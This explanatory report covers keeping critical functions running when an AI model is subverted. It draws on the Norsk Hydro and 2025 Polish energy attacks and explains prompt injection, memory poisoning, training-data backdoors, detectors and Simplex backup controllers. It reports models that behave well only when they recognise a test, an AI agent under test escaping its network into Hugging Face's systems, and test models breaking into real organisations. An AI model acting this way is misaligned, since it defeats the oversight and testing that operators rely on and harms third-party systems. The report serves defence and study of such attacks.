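# Keeping critical functions running after an AI model has been subverted

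## What does cyber resilience promise once an attacker is inside?

Cyber resilience is the ability of a system that depends on computers to keep doing its essential work during and after an attack. It is a branch of systems engineering that assumes some attacks will succeed. Engineers in power plants, hospitals and factories have long planned for burst pipes and dead disks. Cyber resilience extends that planning to intruders who want to do damage and may stay hidden for a long time. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the problem harder, because an attacker may be able to steer the model that does the essential work while the model continues to answer normally.

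The standard reference comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes "cyber resiliency". Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, define it as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" trouble in any system that depends on computing resources, whether the trouble is a deliberate attack, a component already compromised, or simply harsh conditions and strain. The four verbs are also the four goals of the discipline:

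- Anticipate: stay prepared, with plans for attacks and for the discovery that a supplier's product was compromised.
- Withstand: continue the essential functions despite the trouble.
- Recover: restore functions during and after it.
- Adapt: change the functions, or the technology behind them, as threats and conditions change.

Once an attacker is inside, the promise of cyber resilience lies mostly in its second goal, withstanding the attack. Ross and colleagues note that an organisation can withstand an attack without detecting it, which matters a great deal for AI. Staff may never notice the intruder, or they may notice the trouble and blame a user's mistake. The third goal, recovery, is difficult because the organisation must decide how far to trust restored functions and data when an attacker may use the confusion to gain a new foothold.

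Cyber resilience assumes that a skilled adversary will get in, because large systems always contain flaws that somebody can find. It also assumes that the adversary will stay, or come back after eviction, so its promise is modest. In some situations, Ross and colleagues write, the best an organisation can do is contain the malicious code, or slow its spread, for long enough to finish its main job.

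Prevention aims to keep the attacker out. Cyber resilience builds on ordinary security and aims to keep the organisation's work going, even if that means sacrificing less important parts of the system. Resilience engineers therefore judge success by whether the work got done, while security practitioners commonly ask whether information stayed confidential, intact and available.

Reliability is the ability of a component to function under stated conditions for a stated time. Those conditions typically leave out deliberate attack, and they cannot include methods that nobody has invented yet. Cyber resilience is closer to fault tolerance, the ability of a system to keep executing its function correctly despite a hardware or software fault, and borrows many of its tools. But an attacker can coordinate and time failures in ways that ordinary faults do not. If each of two independent pumps fails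 on one day in a thousand, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. An attacker with a password that works on both can stop them together on the coldest day of the year. Even the older disciplines of resilience and survivability engineering mostly assume that a disruption will be evident, an assumption that NIST's threat model does not make.

### Stopping safely and carrying on

A critical function is a task that must continue, perhaps at a lower level, for a service to meet its purpose or stay safe. A district heating plant, for example, must keep supplying hot water but can delay invoicing. Graceful degradation means reducing performance in planned steps that preserve the critical functions. The plant would give up its efficiency targets first, then remote control, and its hot water supply last.

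Engineers distinguish systems that reach a safe state after a failure from systems that keep working, but they disagree on the terms. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) surveys the definitions and finds them partly ambiguous and overlapping. It cites the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who calls a system fail-safe if it can detect a failure and quickly reach a safe state, and fail-operational if it continues to provide a minimal level of service. Other authors reserve "fail-operational" for systems that lose no performance and call those that continue with reduced performance "fail-degraded". Kopetz's usage suits cyber resilience best because the discipline tries to protect a minimal level of service.

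The physical world around a system determines which of the two it needs. A train can brake to a standstill without harming anyone. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a heating plant in January can stop for an hour but hardly for a week. Kopetz insists that the safe state is a condition of the train, not of its computer, so a controller that shuts itself down has not made the train safe if it keeps rolling. The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, which Stolte and colleagues also report, adds that a component is fail-safe only for a specified kind of failure in a specified situation, so an attacker looks for a kind of failure that nobody specified.

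Kopetz's definition of fail-safe also depends on detection, because a system that does not detect its own failure never begins to move towards the safe state. The "safe mode" control in NIST's catalogue of security controls has the same dependence. According to CSF Tools' *CP*, an online copy of the catalogue's contingency-planning controls, the system enters a restricted mode of operation when conditions that the organisation has defined "are detected". The control is sensible, and NIST includes it at every level of its baseline for industrial equipment, but it does nothing against an intruder who triggers none of those conditions.

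### Which techniques need the intruder to be found

In a note on threat detection, Ross and colleagues explain that adversaries can establish a covert presence in a system and keep it for months or years before anyone discovers them. In the worst case, no one ever does. Many of the techniques in NIST's framework therefore don't assume that anyone has detected an adversary. Others are responses that need a trigger, and two are themselves methods of detection.

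Eight of the framework's fourteen techniques work without detecting the attack. Another three require detection only in some variants, which NIST classifies individually. For example, a barrier put up in response to an attack depends on detection, but one in place from the start does not.

| Technique | What it does | Must someone detect something first? |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Uses different designs or suppliers, so that one flaw does not defeat everything | No |
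| Redundancy | Keeps several protected copies of critical resources | No |
| Non-persistence | Creates resources when needed and discards them after a limited time | No |
| Substantiated integrity | Checks critical elements for corruption | No, and it helps detection |
| Coordinated protection | Makes an attacker overcome several safeguards that work together | No |
| Deception | Misleads the attacker or hides critical assets | No |
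| Realignment | Reduces connections between critical and non-critical services | No |
| Unpredictability | Makes changes at random | No |
| Segmentation | Separates parts by criticality and trustworthiness | No for predefined boundaries; yes for boundaries drawn in response |
| Privilege restriction | Limits what users and components may do | No for limits based on trust or attributes; yes for limits that tighten in response |
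| Dynamic positioning | Spreads functions out or moves them around | No for spreading them; yes for moving them in response |
| Adaptive response | Changes the course of action to manage a risk | Yes, or an advance warning |
| Analytic monitoring | Watches for signs of trouble and damage | This is detection |
| Contextual awareness | Maintains a current picture of functions, threats and options | This is detection |

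Non-persistence is the simplest example of a defence that works without detecting the attacker. If a server wipes itself every night and restarts from a clean stored copy, an intruder's code on that server is gone by morning, whether or not anyone knew it was there. Predefined segmentation works the same way. A network that never allows office computers to reach a turbine controller blocks an attacker on one of those computers, even if nobody has detected the attacker.

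Substantiated integrity is hard to place in the scheme, and NIST names it twice. An integrity check can run on a schedule, without any prior suspicion, but it produces a finding that something has changed, which can trigger the techniques that need a trigger. Adaptive response is one of these. Ross and colleagues' chart of how the techniques interact marks it as dependent on analytic monitoring, which their key defines as being ineffective without it, so an intruder who evades the monitoring also makes the response ineffective.

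Techniques that do not depend on detection can still fail against an undetected attacker. The nightly wipe is useless if the stored copy already contains the malicious code. Two redundant machines with the same flaw are vulnerable to the same attack. A segment boundary holds only as long as the device that enforces it is uncompromised. Each of these techniques works without finding the intruder but requires trusting some other component, so its value depends on how well founded that trust is.

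### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium and energy company, discovered ransomware on its network in the early hours of 19 March 2019. Attackers use ransomware to lock a victim's data and demand payment for its release. Two Hydro managers said in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* that an employee had opened an attachment in an e-mail from somebody he knew well. The attackers then reached an IT platform shared by all the company's business areas, with 32,000 employees in 40 countries. The company had to warn staff with a handwritten notice at the main entrance because nobody could use a printer.

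Hydro announced the same day that it had isolated all its plants and was switching to manual operation as far as possible. Energy, bauxite and alumina production ran as normal. The smelters in Norway also kept up normal production, with more manual work. The damage was mainly in Extruded Solutions, the division that presses aluminium into shaped profiles. Several of its plants stopped because they could not connect to their production systems.

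That division's output shows how operations degraded and slowly recovered. Three days after the attack, it ran at about 50 percent of normal capacity (Hydro, *Update on cyber attack March 22*). After a week, three of its units had reached 70 to 80 percent, while the fourth, Building Systems, remained almost at a standstill (Hydro, *Update on cyber attack March 26*). Two days later, the three units were at 80 to 85 percent and Building Systems was at 40 to 50 (Hydro, *Update on cyber attack March 28*, 2019). By April 5, most of the company's production was back at or near normal levels, though reporting, billing and invoicing still lagged (Hydro, *Update on cyber attack April 5*, 2019).

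Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019) attributes the near-normal output outside Extruded Solutions to "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures". A Hydro manager told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that, for most of the group, the experience was like throwing out every computer and mobile phone and trying to keep going for six to eight weeks. Documented losses came to more than 800 million Norwegian kroner.

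Much of what kept running did so because of arrangements that were in place before the attack and didn't depend on anyone noticing the attackers. Most factories did not rely directly on the common IT platform and could go on producing, at least until they ran short of order books and customer lists. The hydropower stations, which Norwegian rules require to be separate from the company's IT platform, were unaffected. A plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium operated almost as usual because its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed out all the orders every Monday.

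Isolating the plants and switching to manual work did require detection; Hydro described both as steps it took after detecting the problem. Ross and colleagues warn that an organisation's own defensive action may cause the disruption it suffers, and Hydro's explanation for the stopped plants, a "lack of ability to connect to the production systems", fits either the ransomware or the isolation. Hydro had also lost some of its ability to work manually, because some machines had run automatically for so long that nobody in the workforce had ever operated them by hand. Retired employees came back to help.

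### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during low temperatures and snowstorms, attackers struck energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, describes the first cases the team investigated. The attackers wrecked the controllers that link substations to the grid operator at no fewer than 30 wind and solar farms, usually by loading corrupted firmware. The operators lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

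Generation continued because it did not need the controllers that the attackers destroyed. That is a good outcome but only moderate evidence of good design. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk too, and that the grid would have stayed stable even if it had lost all 30 sites. The resilience came partly from the size of the grid and partly from what the attackers did or did not attempt.

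At a large heat-and-power plant with nearly half a million customers, security software detected and halted a wiper, a program that destroys files, in December. Someone had been inside the plant's network as early as March, stealing passwords and looking for industrial control systems, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people carried out the December attack. The antivirus software missed the wiper, but a second layer of security software had planted canary files, which raise an alarm when a program starts to change them. A wiper has to change files to destroy them, so it set off the alarm, and the software halted it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. A modified version failed later the same day.

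A third case took longer to understand. CERT Polska (2026) investigated it for more than three months before presenting it in August, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers targeted a smaller heat-and-power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. They got in through a wind farm's cellular router and a private mobile network, and spent a week exploring the plant's systems. Then they switched its industrial controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, and the plant stopped its combined production of heat and power.

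The operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded backups of the control logic. The outage was short, although CERT Polska does not give its length, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The company at first blamed the contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time. Recovery began at about 7:30 a.m., and the attackers remained active in the network until about 10:10. The operators therefore withstood the attack and began to recover while they still thought it was an accident and the attackers could still reach the network. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, which slowed the investigation.

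### When the compromised part does the critical work

The Norwegian and Polish victims had two advantages. First, the systems the attackers damaged were mostly separate from the ones that did the physical work, or the operators had sound copies to reload. Second, the damage was visible. Screens went dark, a turbine stopped, and people acted within minutes or hours, even when they were wrong about the cause.

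A subverted AI model can remove both advantages. A model is subverted when an attacker can steer its behaviour through its inputs, its memory, the software around it or its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). If such a model sets the load on a heating plant's boilers, the compromised part performs the critical function. Resilience engineering would recommend sacrificing a less critical component to contain the attack, but the operators cannot sacrifice this one unless a fallback can keep the water heated. The fallback could be a simpler controller, a set of rules, another model or a human crew.

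The model may also appear to work normally, responding on time with well-formed and mostly correct answers. Engineers call it silent degradation when a system stays available and responsive while its outputs become wrong. Ross and colleagues note in a footnote that a resource can be untrustworthy even if it appears to perform correctly. In conventional software, an integrity check can at least compare a program with its approved version, but that comparison finds nothing if the attacker steers an unaltered model through the material it reads.

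Testing the model's behaviour is the natural alternative, but it also has a weakness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models distinguish test settings from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. They are discussing developers' safety tests, not intruders. But a health check on a deployed model is also a test, and a model that recognises it can pass by behaving well only while it is being tested.

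NIST's division matters in practice for a system of this kind, because techniques that depend on an alarm may never be triggered, including the safe mode an operator might have counted on as the last resort. Techniques that don't need detection remain available, but they help only if the attacker has not reached the components they rely on: the backup controller, the barrier around the model, the second model, and the stored clean copy.

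## How can a deployed model be subverted without anyone noticing?

The location of a compromise determines whether a barrier, a backup or a clean copy helps against a subverted model. Suppose the heating plant uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, to read maintenance reports and issue work orders. An attacker could hide an instruction in one of the reports, plant a false record in the notes the model keeps between jobs, alter its weights, or tamper with the software that runs it. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that these routes can all lead to the same actions, though each leaves different evidence and needs a different repair. An operator who sees only a wrong work order can't tell which route the attacker took.

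| Where the compromise lives | How long it lasts | Who can introduce it | What evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current input | Until the model is done with that input, unless something copies it into storage | Anyone whose text or signal reaches the model | The input itself, if the operator logs it |
| Stored memory or retrieved documents | As long as the record stays in the store | Anyone who can write to the store, or get the model to save something there | The record, and its origin if the store tracks that |
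| Weights: poisoned training data | As long as the model is in use, and often through further training | Anyone who can get documents into the training data | The documents, if the developer kept them; the model file matches the approved version |
| Weights: malicious fine-tuning | As long as anyone uses the altered version | Whoever adapts or repackages the model | Differences from the original model, which honest adaptation also causes |
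| Weights: swapped file | Until someone reinstalls the approved file | Anyone who can write to the server or download site | A file that no longer matches its approved version |
| Serving software and tools | Until someone removes or rebuilds the affected part | Suppliers of libraries and add-ons, or an intruder on the server | Changed files, unexpected network traffic and tool calls |

A swapped file is the easiest of these to catch. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) recommends checking any externally sourced model with a digital signature or a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. But a matching checksum proves only that the operator has the file the supplier approved. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the model was already compromised when the supplier approved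 it, and the checksum will still match.

Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, describe another gap. Operators often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, and researchers have shown that compression itself can activate planted behaviour. Tests of the full-size model would therefore not reveal how the compressed version behaves.

### Inputs and stored records

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The attacker needs no access to the model, only a way to get text in front of it. The danger is greatest with agents, which are models connected to tools that let them send messages, change files or place orders. NIST's AI centre tested several agents built on models from 2025, all with unaltered weights. According to Matsuoka, the agent based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to send out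 passwords or similar secrets in 37 percent of the relevant runs, compared with an average of 4 percent for configurations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

A boiler controller that reads only temperatures and pressures has no text for an attacker to hijack, but an attacker can still manipulate its inputs. In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a small change to an input that causes the model to produce a wrong result. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known example in which a model correctly recognised a school bus, then labelled it an ostrich after researchers added faint noise to the picture. Smith and Ingram caution that many such attacks rely on detailed calculations about the model that a real attacker may be unable to make. Tampering with the AI directly is often more practical for someone who has already broken into the computer system.

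An injected instruction normally disappears when the model moves on to its next job, but it lasts longer if the model stores it. Many agents keep notes from earlier jobs or look up documents in a company archive. An attacker who gets a record into either store can influence every job that retrieves that record. Researchers tested an attack of this kind, called AgentPoison, on three agents built for driving, answering questions and healthcare. Matsuoka reports average success rates above 80 percent with less than 0.1 percent of the stored material poisoned, while normal performance fell by less than 1 percent.

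An attacker can also use the agent's memory to delay an attack. One message can store a conditional rule there, and another can activate it weeks later. Neither message looks very suspicious on its own. Replacing the model would not remove the rule, because the rule is in the memory.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. In an early demonstration from 2017, a model mistook stop signs with a yellow square on them for speed limit signs. It worked normally on signs without the square, so ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the problem.

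*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much training data an attacker needs to control. The team included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from text taken mostly from the public web. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

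A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as noticeable damage. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

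Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly and colleagues got the same result when they planted a switch from English to German in an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and when they fine-tuned two models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to answer harmful requests after a trigger.

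An operator would notice gibberish at once, and the study does not establish that 250 documents could plant a subtle behavior, such as ordering slightly too little fuel whenever a certain supplier's name appears. The largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a raw model into a useful assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

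A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, running a command of the attacker's choosing, and tested whether it survived clean post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), including some poisoned ones, and then used clean post-training to make each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

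With 0.1 percent of the training text poisoned, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. The trigger was a company name in a folder path, which could occur naturally on the victim's machine. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 percent. Success rose with model size, and the smallest agent reached 13.1 percent with the folder-path trigger.

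Poisoning 0.1 percent of the text took about 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. But the largest agent still produced the command in some tests when only 0.0005 percent of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning, because on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command and performed about as well as clean ones.

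Clean post-training sometimes disables a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor through fine-tuning, and it stopped working after they trained the model on clean preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. The same method left the backdoor of Hu and colleagues essentially unchanged. The results may differ because the clean data in the first case taught the model to avoid harmful answers, which directly opposed the planted behaviour, while the clean data in the second case had little to do with running commands. An operator who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't tell which case applies.

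The user may see nothing wrong while a backdoor is active. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that gives the same visible answer whether or not the trigger is present, but makes a hidden tool call when it is. At the heating plant, the shift supervisor could read a good summary of a maintenance report while the agent sent the report to somebody else, and only a log of the agent's actions would contain the evidence.

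### The undetectability theorem

A backdoor that behavioural tests miss may also be impossible, in practice, to find by inspecting the model's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for some models, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it flip the model's decision on any application by changing a few insignificant digits.

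In the formal version, an honest procedure called Train returns a classifier h, which assigns each input x to one of two classes, +1 or −1. A backdoor consists of two other procedures, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor returns a classifier h̃ and a key. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns a very similar input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

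If the inspector can only submit inputs and read the outputs (black-box access), the theorem covers any classifier. The attacker adds a hidden check that flips the output when an input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, and much of internet security already relies on the same assumption. An inspector who could read the model's internals might still find the check.

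With white-box access, the inspector has the complete model, including its weights and training data. The proof for this case covers only two simple kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer. The developer draws the first set of weights at random, and training adjusts the rest. The attacker follows the prescribed training exactly and tampers only with the random draw, hiding a faint pattern in it.

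Finding that pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. For the networks that use random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which amounts to distinguishing truly random points from points with a slight regularity along one unknown direction. For the networks that use the common "ReLU" units, it is sparse principal component analysis, the search for a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

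Neither white-box proof applies to the language models that companies deploy. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons. The proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of a trained model's weights. The proofs also do not address the complications of passing a signal through many layers. Other researchers have constructed white-box backdoors for language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling a program to hide how it works. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) consider these constructions still far from practical.

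Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Under these conditions, the statistical distance between the backdoored and honest models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the compression is strong, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The key lets the attacker produce pairs of very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. They also report that, in the 2022 construction based on Fourier features, someone without the key can find manipulated inputs that work better than the attacker's. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) pursues the same goal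 for modern image classifiers.

The attacker in these theorems controls the training itself. An attacker who can only add documents to the training data is weaker, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted this way would probably be detectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit for attacks in which a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers and reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The training procedure that installs the rule is itself a way of learning it from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the model can't learn it either and the backdoor does not work.

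Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with the proof. None of the backdoors was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and an operator who doesn't know the backdoor exists won't have them. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting that a model has one.

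### What detectors find in practice

The backdoors that researchers plant by ordinary fine-tuning leave traces, and detectors have become good at finding some of them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It exploits the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise the examples that poisoned it. The scanner works in four steps:

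1. It prompts the model in a way that often makes it reproduce training examples.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in the output.
3. It ranks these fragments by how strongly they disturb the model's internal workings and make its output more predictable or different from normal.
4. It adds the ten highest-ranked fragments to ordinary prompts and measures whether the model's behaviour changes.

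The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found more of the fixed-sentence backdoors than two recent detectors did, including one that had to know the planted behaviour in advance.

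These are strong results against a known type of backdoor, but Bullwinkel and colleagues had planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves. The last step also used a different measure for each type, so the scanner might miss a third kind of planted behaviour. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could make the trigger harder to reconstruct by training a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

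In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a model that they assume to be clean to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models differ. Prompts related to the trigger tend to rank near the top, where a human inspector can look for a common theme.

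The method ranked relevant prompts well above chance for backdoors from several research groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, one score for a backdoor triggered by enthusiasm for Harry Potter was 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The same score for a backdoor triggered by a fixed string of characters was only 0.40, compared with 0.17. The method needs a clean reference model and test prompts that come close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few such prompts, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. When they tried the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of the memorisation it relies on.

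Both methods need the model's files, so a plant that rents its model over the internet has to rely on the provider to scan it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner does not work on models available only through an online interface, and advises against treating it as a "silver bullet".

### Documented compromises

In documented attacks on AI products, ordinary malicious code and add-ons are more prominent than backdoors in weights. In early 2024, security researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. Loading one of these models could run an attacker's program on the user's computer. Smith and Ingram report that models exploiting the same weakness were still appearing there in early 2025.

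Malicious "skills" are a closer example of how a working agent can be subverted. A skill is an add-on that gives an agent instructions for a task, often with program code. Matsuoka describes a 2026 study that examined 98,380 skills from two public registries and confirmed 157 as malicious. Some stole data and others hijacked the agent. A single actor imitating well-known brands was responsible for 54.1 percent of the malicious skills. All 157 disappeared from the registries after the researchers reported them, but Matsuoka does not say how long they had been available.

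In July 2026, a break-in at Hugging Face showed how an attacker might reach the model files that other organisations depend on. The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. It escaped from the test network, got into Hugging Face's production systems and gained write access to some of the company's source code. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agent took between 9 and 13 July. The company's security policies blocked the most dangerous step, and its investigators found no unauthorised change to any public model, dataset or software package. If the agent had altered a popular model, users would have downloaded the compromised version from a source they trusted. Matsuoka's account does not give the time between the first intrusion and its discovery.

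The incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. It found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations, because a misunderstanding with a partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the break-ins. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour, but 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time.

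None of these cases involved a backdoor in a deployed model's weights, so they don't show how long it would take to discover one. A compromise becomes public only after someone notices it, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

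## Can a backup controller keep a machine safe from a hostile AI controller?

Backdoor detectors look for something wrong with the model. When an AI controls a physical machine, engineers can monitor the machine instead. A cart obeys the same laws of motion no matter who steers it, so a small, trusted program can calculate whether the brakes would still stop the cart in time, and apply them before it is too late.

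Control engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and takes over when that path, plus a safety margin, would meet the terrain, so it did not have to establish that the pilot was unconscious.

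An AI controller can take the pilot's place in this arrangement, but a controller that may be hostile must not have access to an off switch. Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and that option helped them to trust it.

### How the Simplex architecture works

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- An advanced controller normally runs the machine. Here it is the AI, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
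- A backup controller does much less, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine safe from a known range of starting conditions.
- A decision module sits between the two controllers and the motors and chooses which controller's commands to pass on.

In each control cycle, the decision module reads the sensors and receives a command from the AI. It predicts the state the machine would reach if the motors carried out that command. If the backup controller could still keep the machine safe starting from that state, the module sends the AI's command to the motors. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command instead.

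This procedure works the same way whether the dangerous command came from a bug, poor training, a backdoor or an intruder. Simplex's trigger is a physical condition, not evidence of an attack. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds for any advanced controller and that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change the controller. An operator could install new versions of the AI, even a poisoned one, without weakening the safety argument.

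That argument holds only if the attacker cannot alter the backup controller, the decision module, the sensors they read or the connection to the motors. The engineers' mathematical model of the machine must also be accurate enough to predict what the backup can do.

### Which states are recoverable?

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to separate states that break no rule from states that are truly safe. The recoverable set contains only the truly safe states, from which the backup controller can still keep the machine within its limits.

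*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable set as the largest set of states with two properties. It contains no unsafe state, and if the machine is in the set with the backup in control, it will still be in the set one step later. The backup can therefore keep the machine in the set indefinitely.

For complicated machines, engineers can rarely calculate the whole set, so they look for a simpler shape that fits inside it. A common choice is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, given by the formula

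xᵀPx < 1

Here x is the list of numbers describing the machine's state, such as positions and speeds, and P is a table of fixed weights. The formula combines them into one number that is zero when the machine is exactly where it should be and grows as it moves away.

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring, whose position p and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1. Their formula is 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v². At p = 0.5 and v = 0.5, the result is 0.625, so the state is inside the ellipsoid. At p = 0.8 and v = 0.8, the result is 1.6, so the state is outside it. The decision module would switch to the backup even though neither limit has been broken, because the weight is already far out and still moving outwards.

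Engineers choose P so that the number always falls while the backup is in control. Once the machine is inside the ellipsoid, the backup can only bring it closer to the centre. Because the ellipsoid leaves out some states that the backup could handle, the module switches earlier than it needs to. This errs on the side of safety but reduces performance.

### A cart with a hostile controller

Checking only the machine's present state is not enough, because the AI keeps control until the next check. Suppose a cart moving at 10 m/s can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², and the decision module checks it every 0.1 seconds. The backup controller only brakes. Stopping from speed v at deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres, which is 10 metres here.

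A module that considered only the present would leave the AI in control with 10.5 metres of clear track ahead. A hostile AI could then accelerate as hard as possible until the next check:

- In 0.1 seconds the cart covers 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 1.015 metres.
- Its speed rises to 10 + 3 × 0.1 = 10.3 m/s.
- Stopping from that speed takes 10.3² / (2 × 5) ≈ 10.61 metres.

The cart therefore needs about 11.6 metres of clear track at the first check. With only 10.5 metres, it would hit the obstacle at about 3.4 m/s even if the backup braked fully from the second check onwards. A correct decision module takes control away from the AI as soon as the clear track falls to 11.6 metres.

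The cart needs the additional 1.6 metres because the module checks only ten times a second. With one check per second, the same cart would need 28.4 metres. The calculation also requires both accelerations to be physical limits. If the limit of 3 m/s² is a software setting on a computer that the attacker controls, the attacker can raise it, and the margin no longer guarantees that the cart will stop in time. If ice halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the cart needs about 22.2 metres, and a module that still assumes dry track will switch too late.

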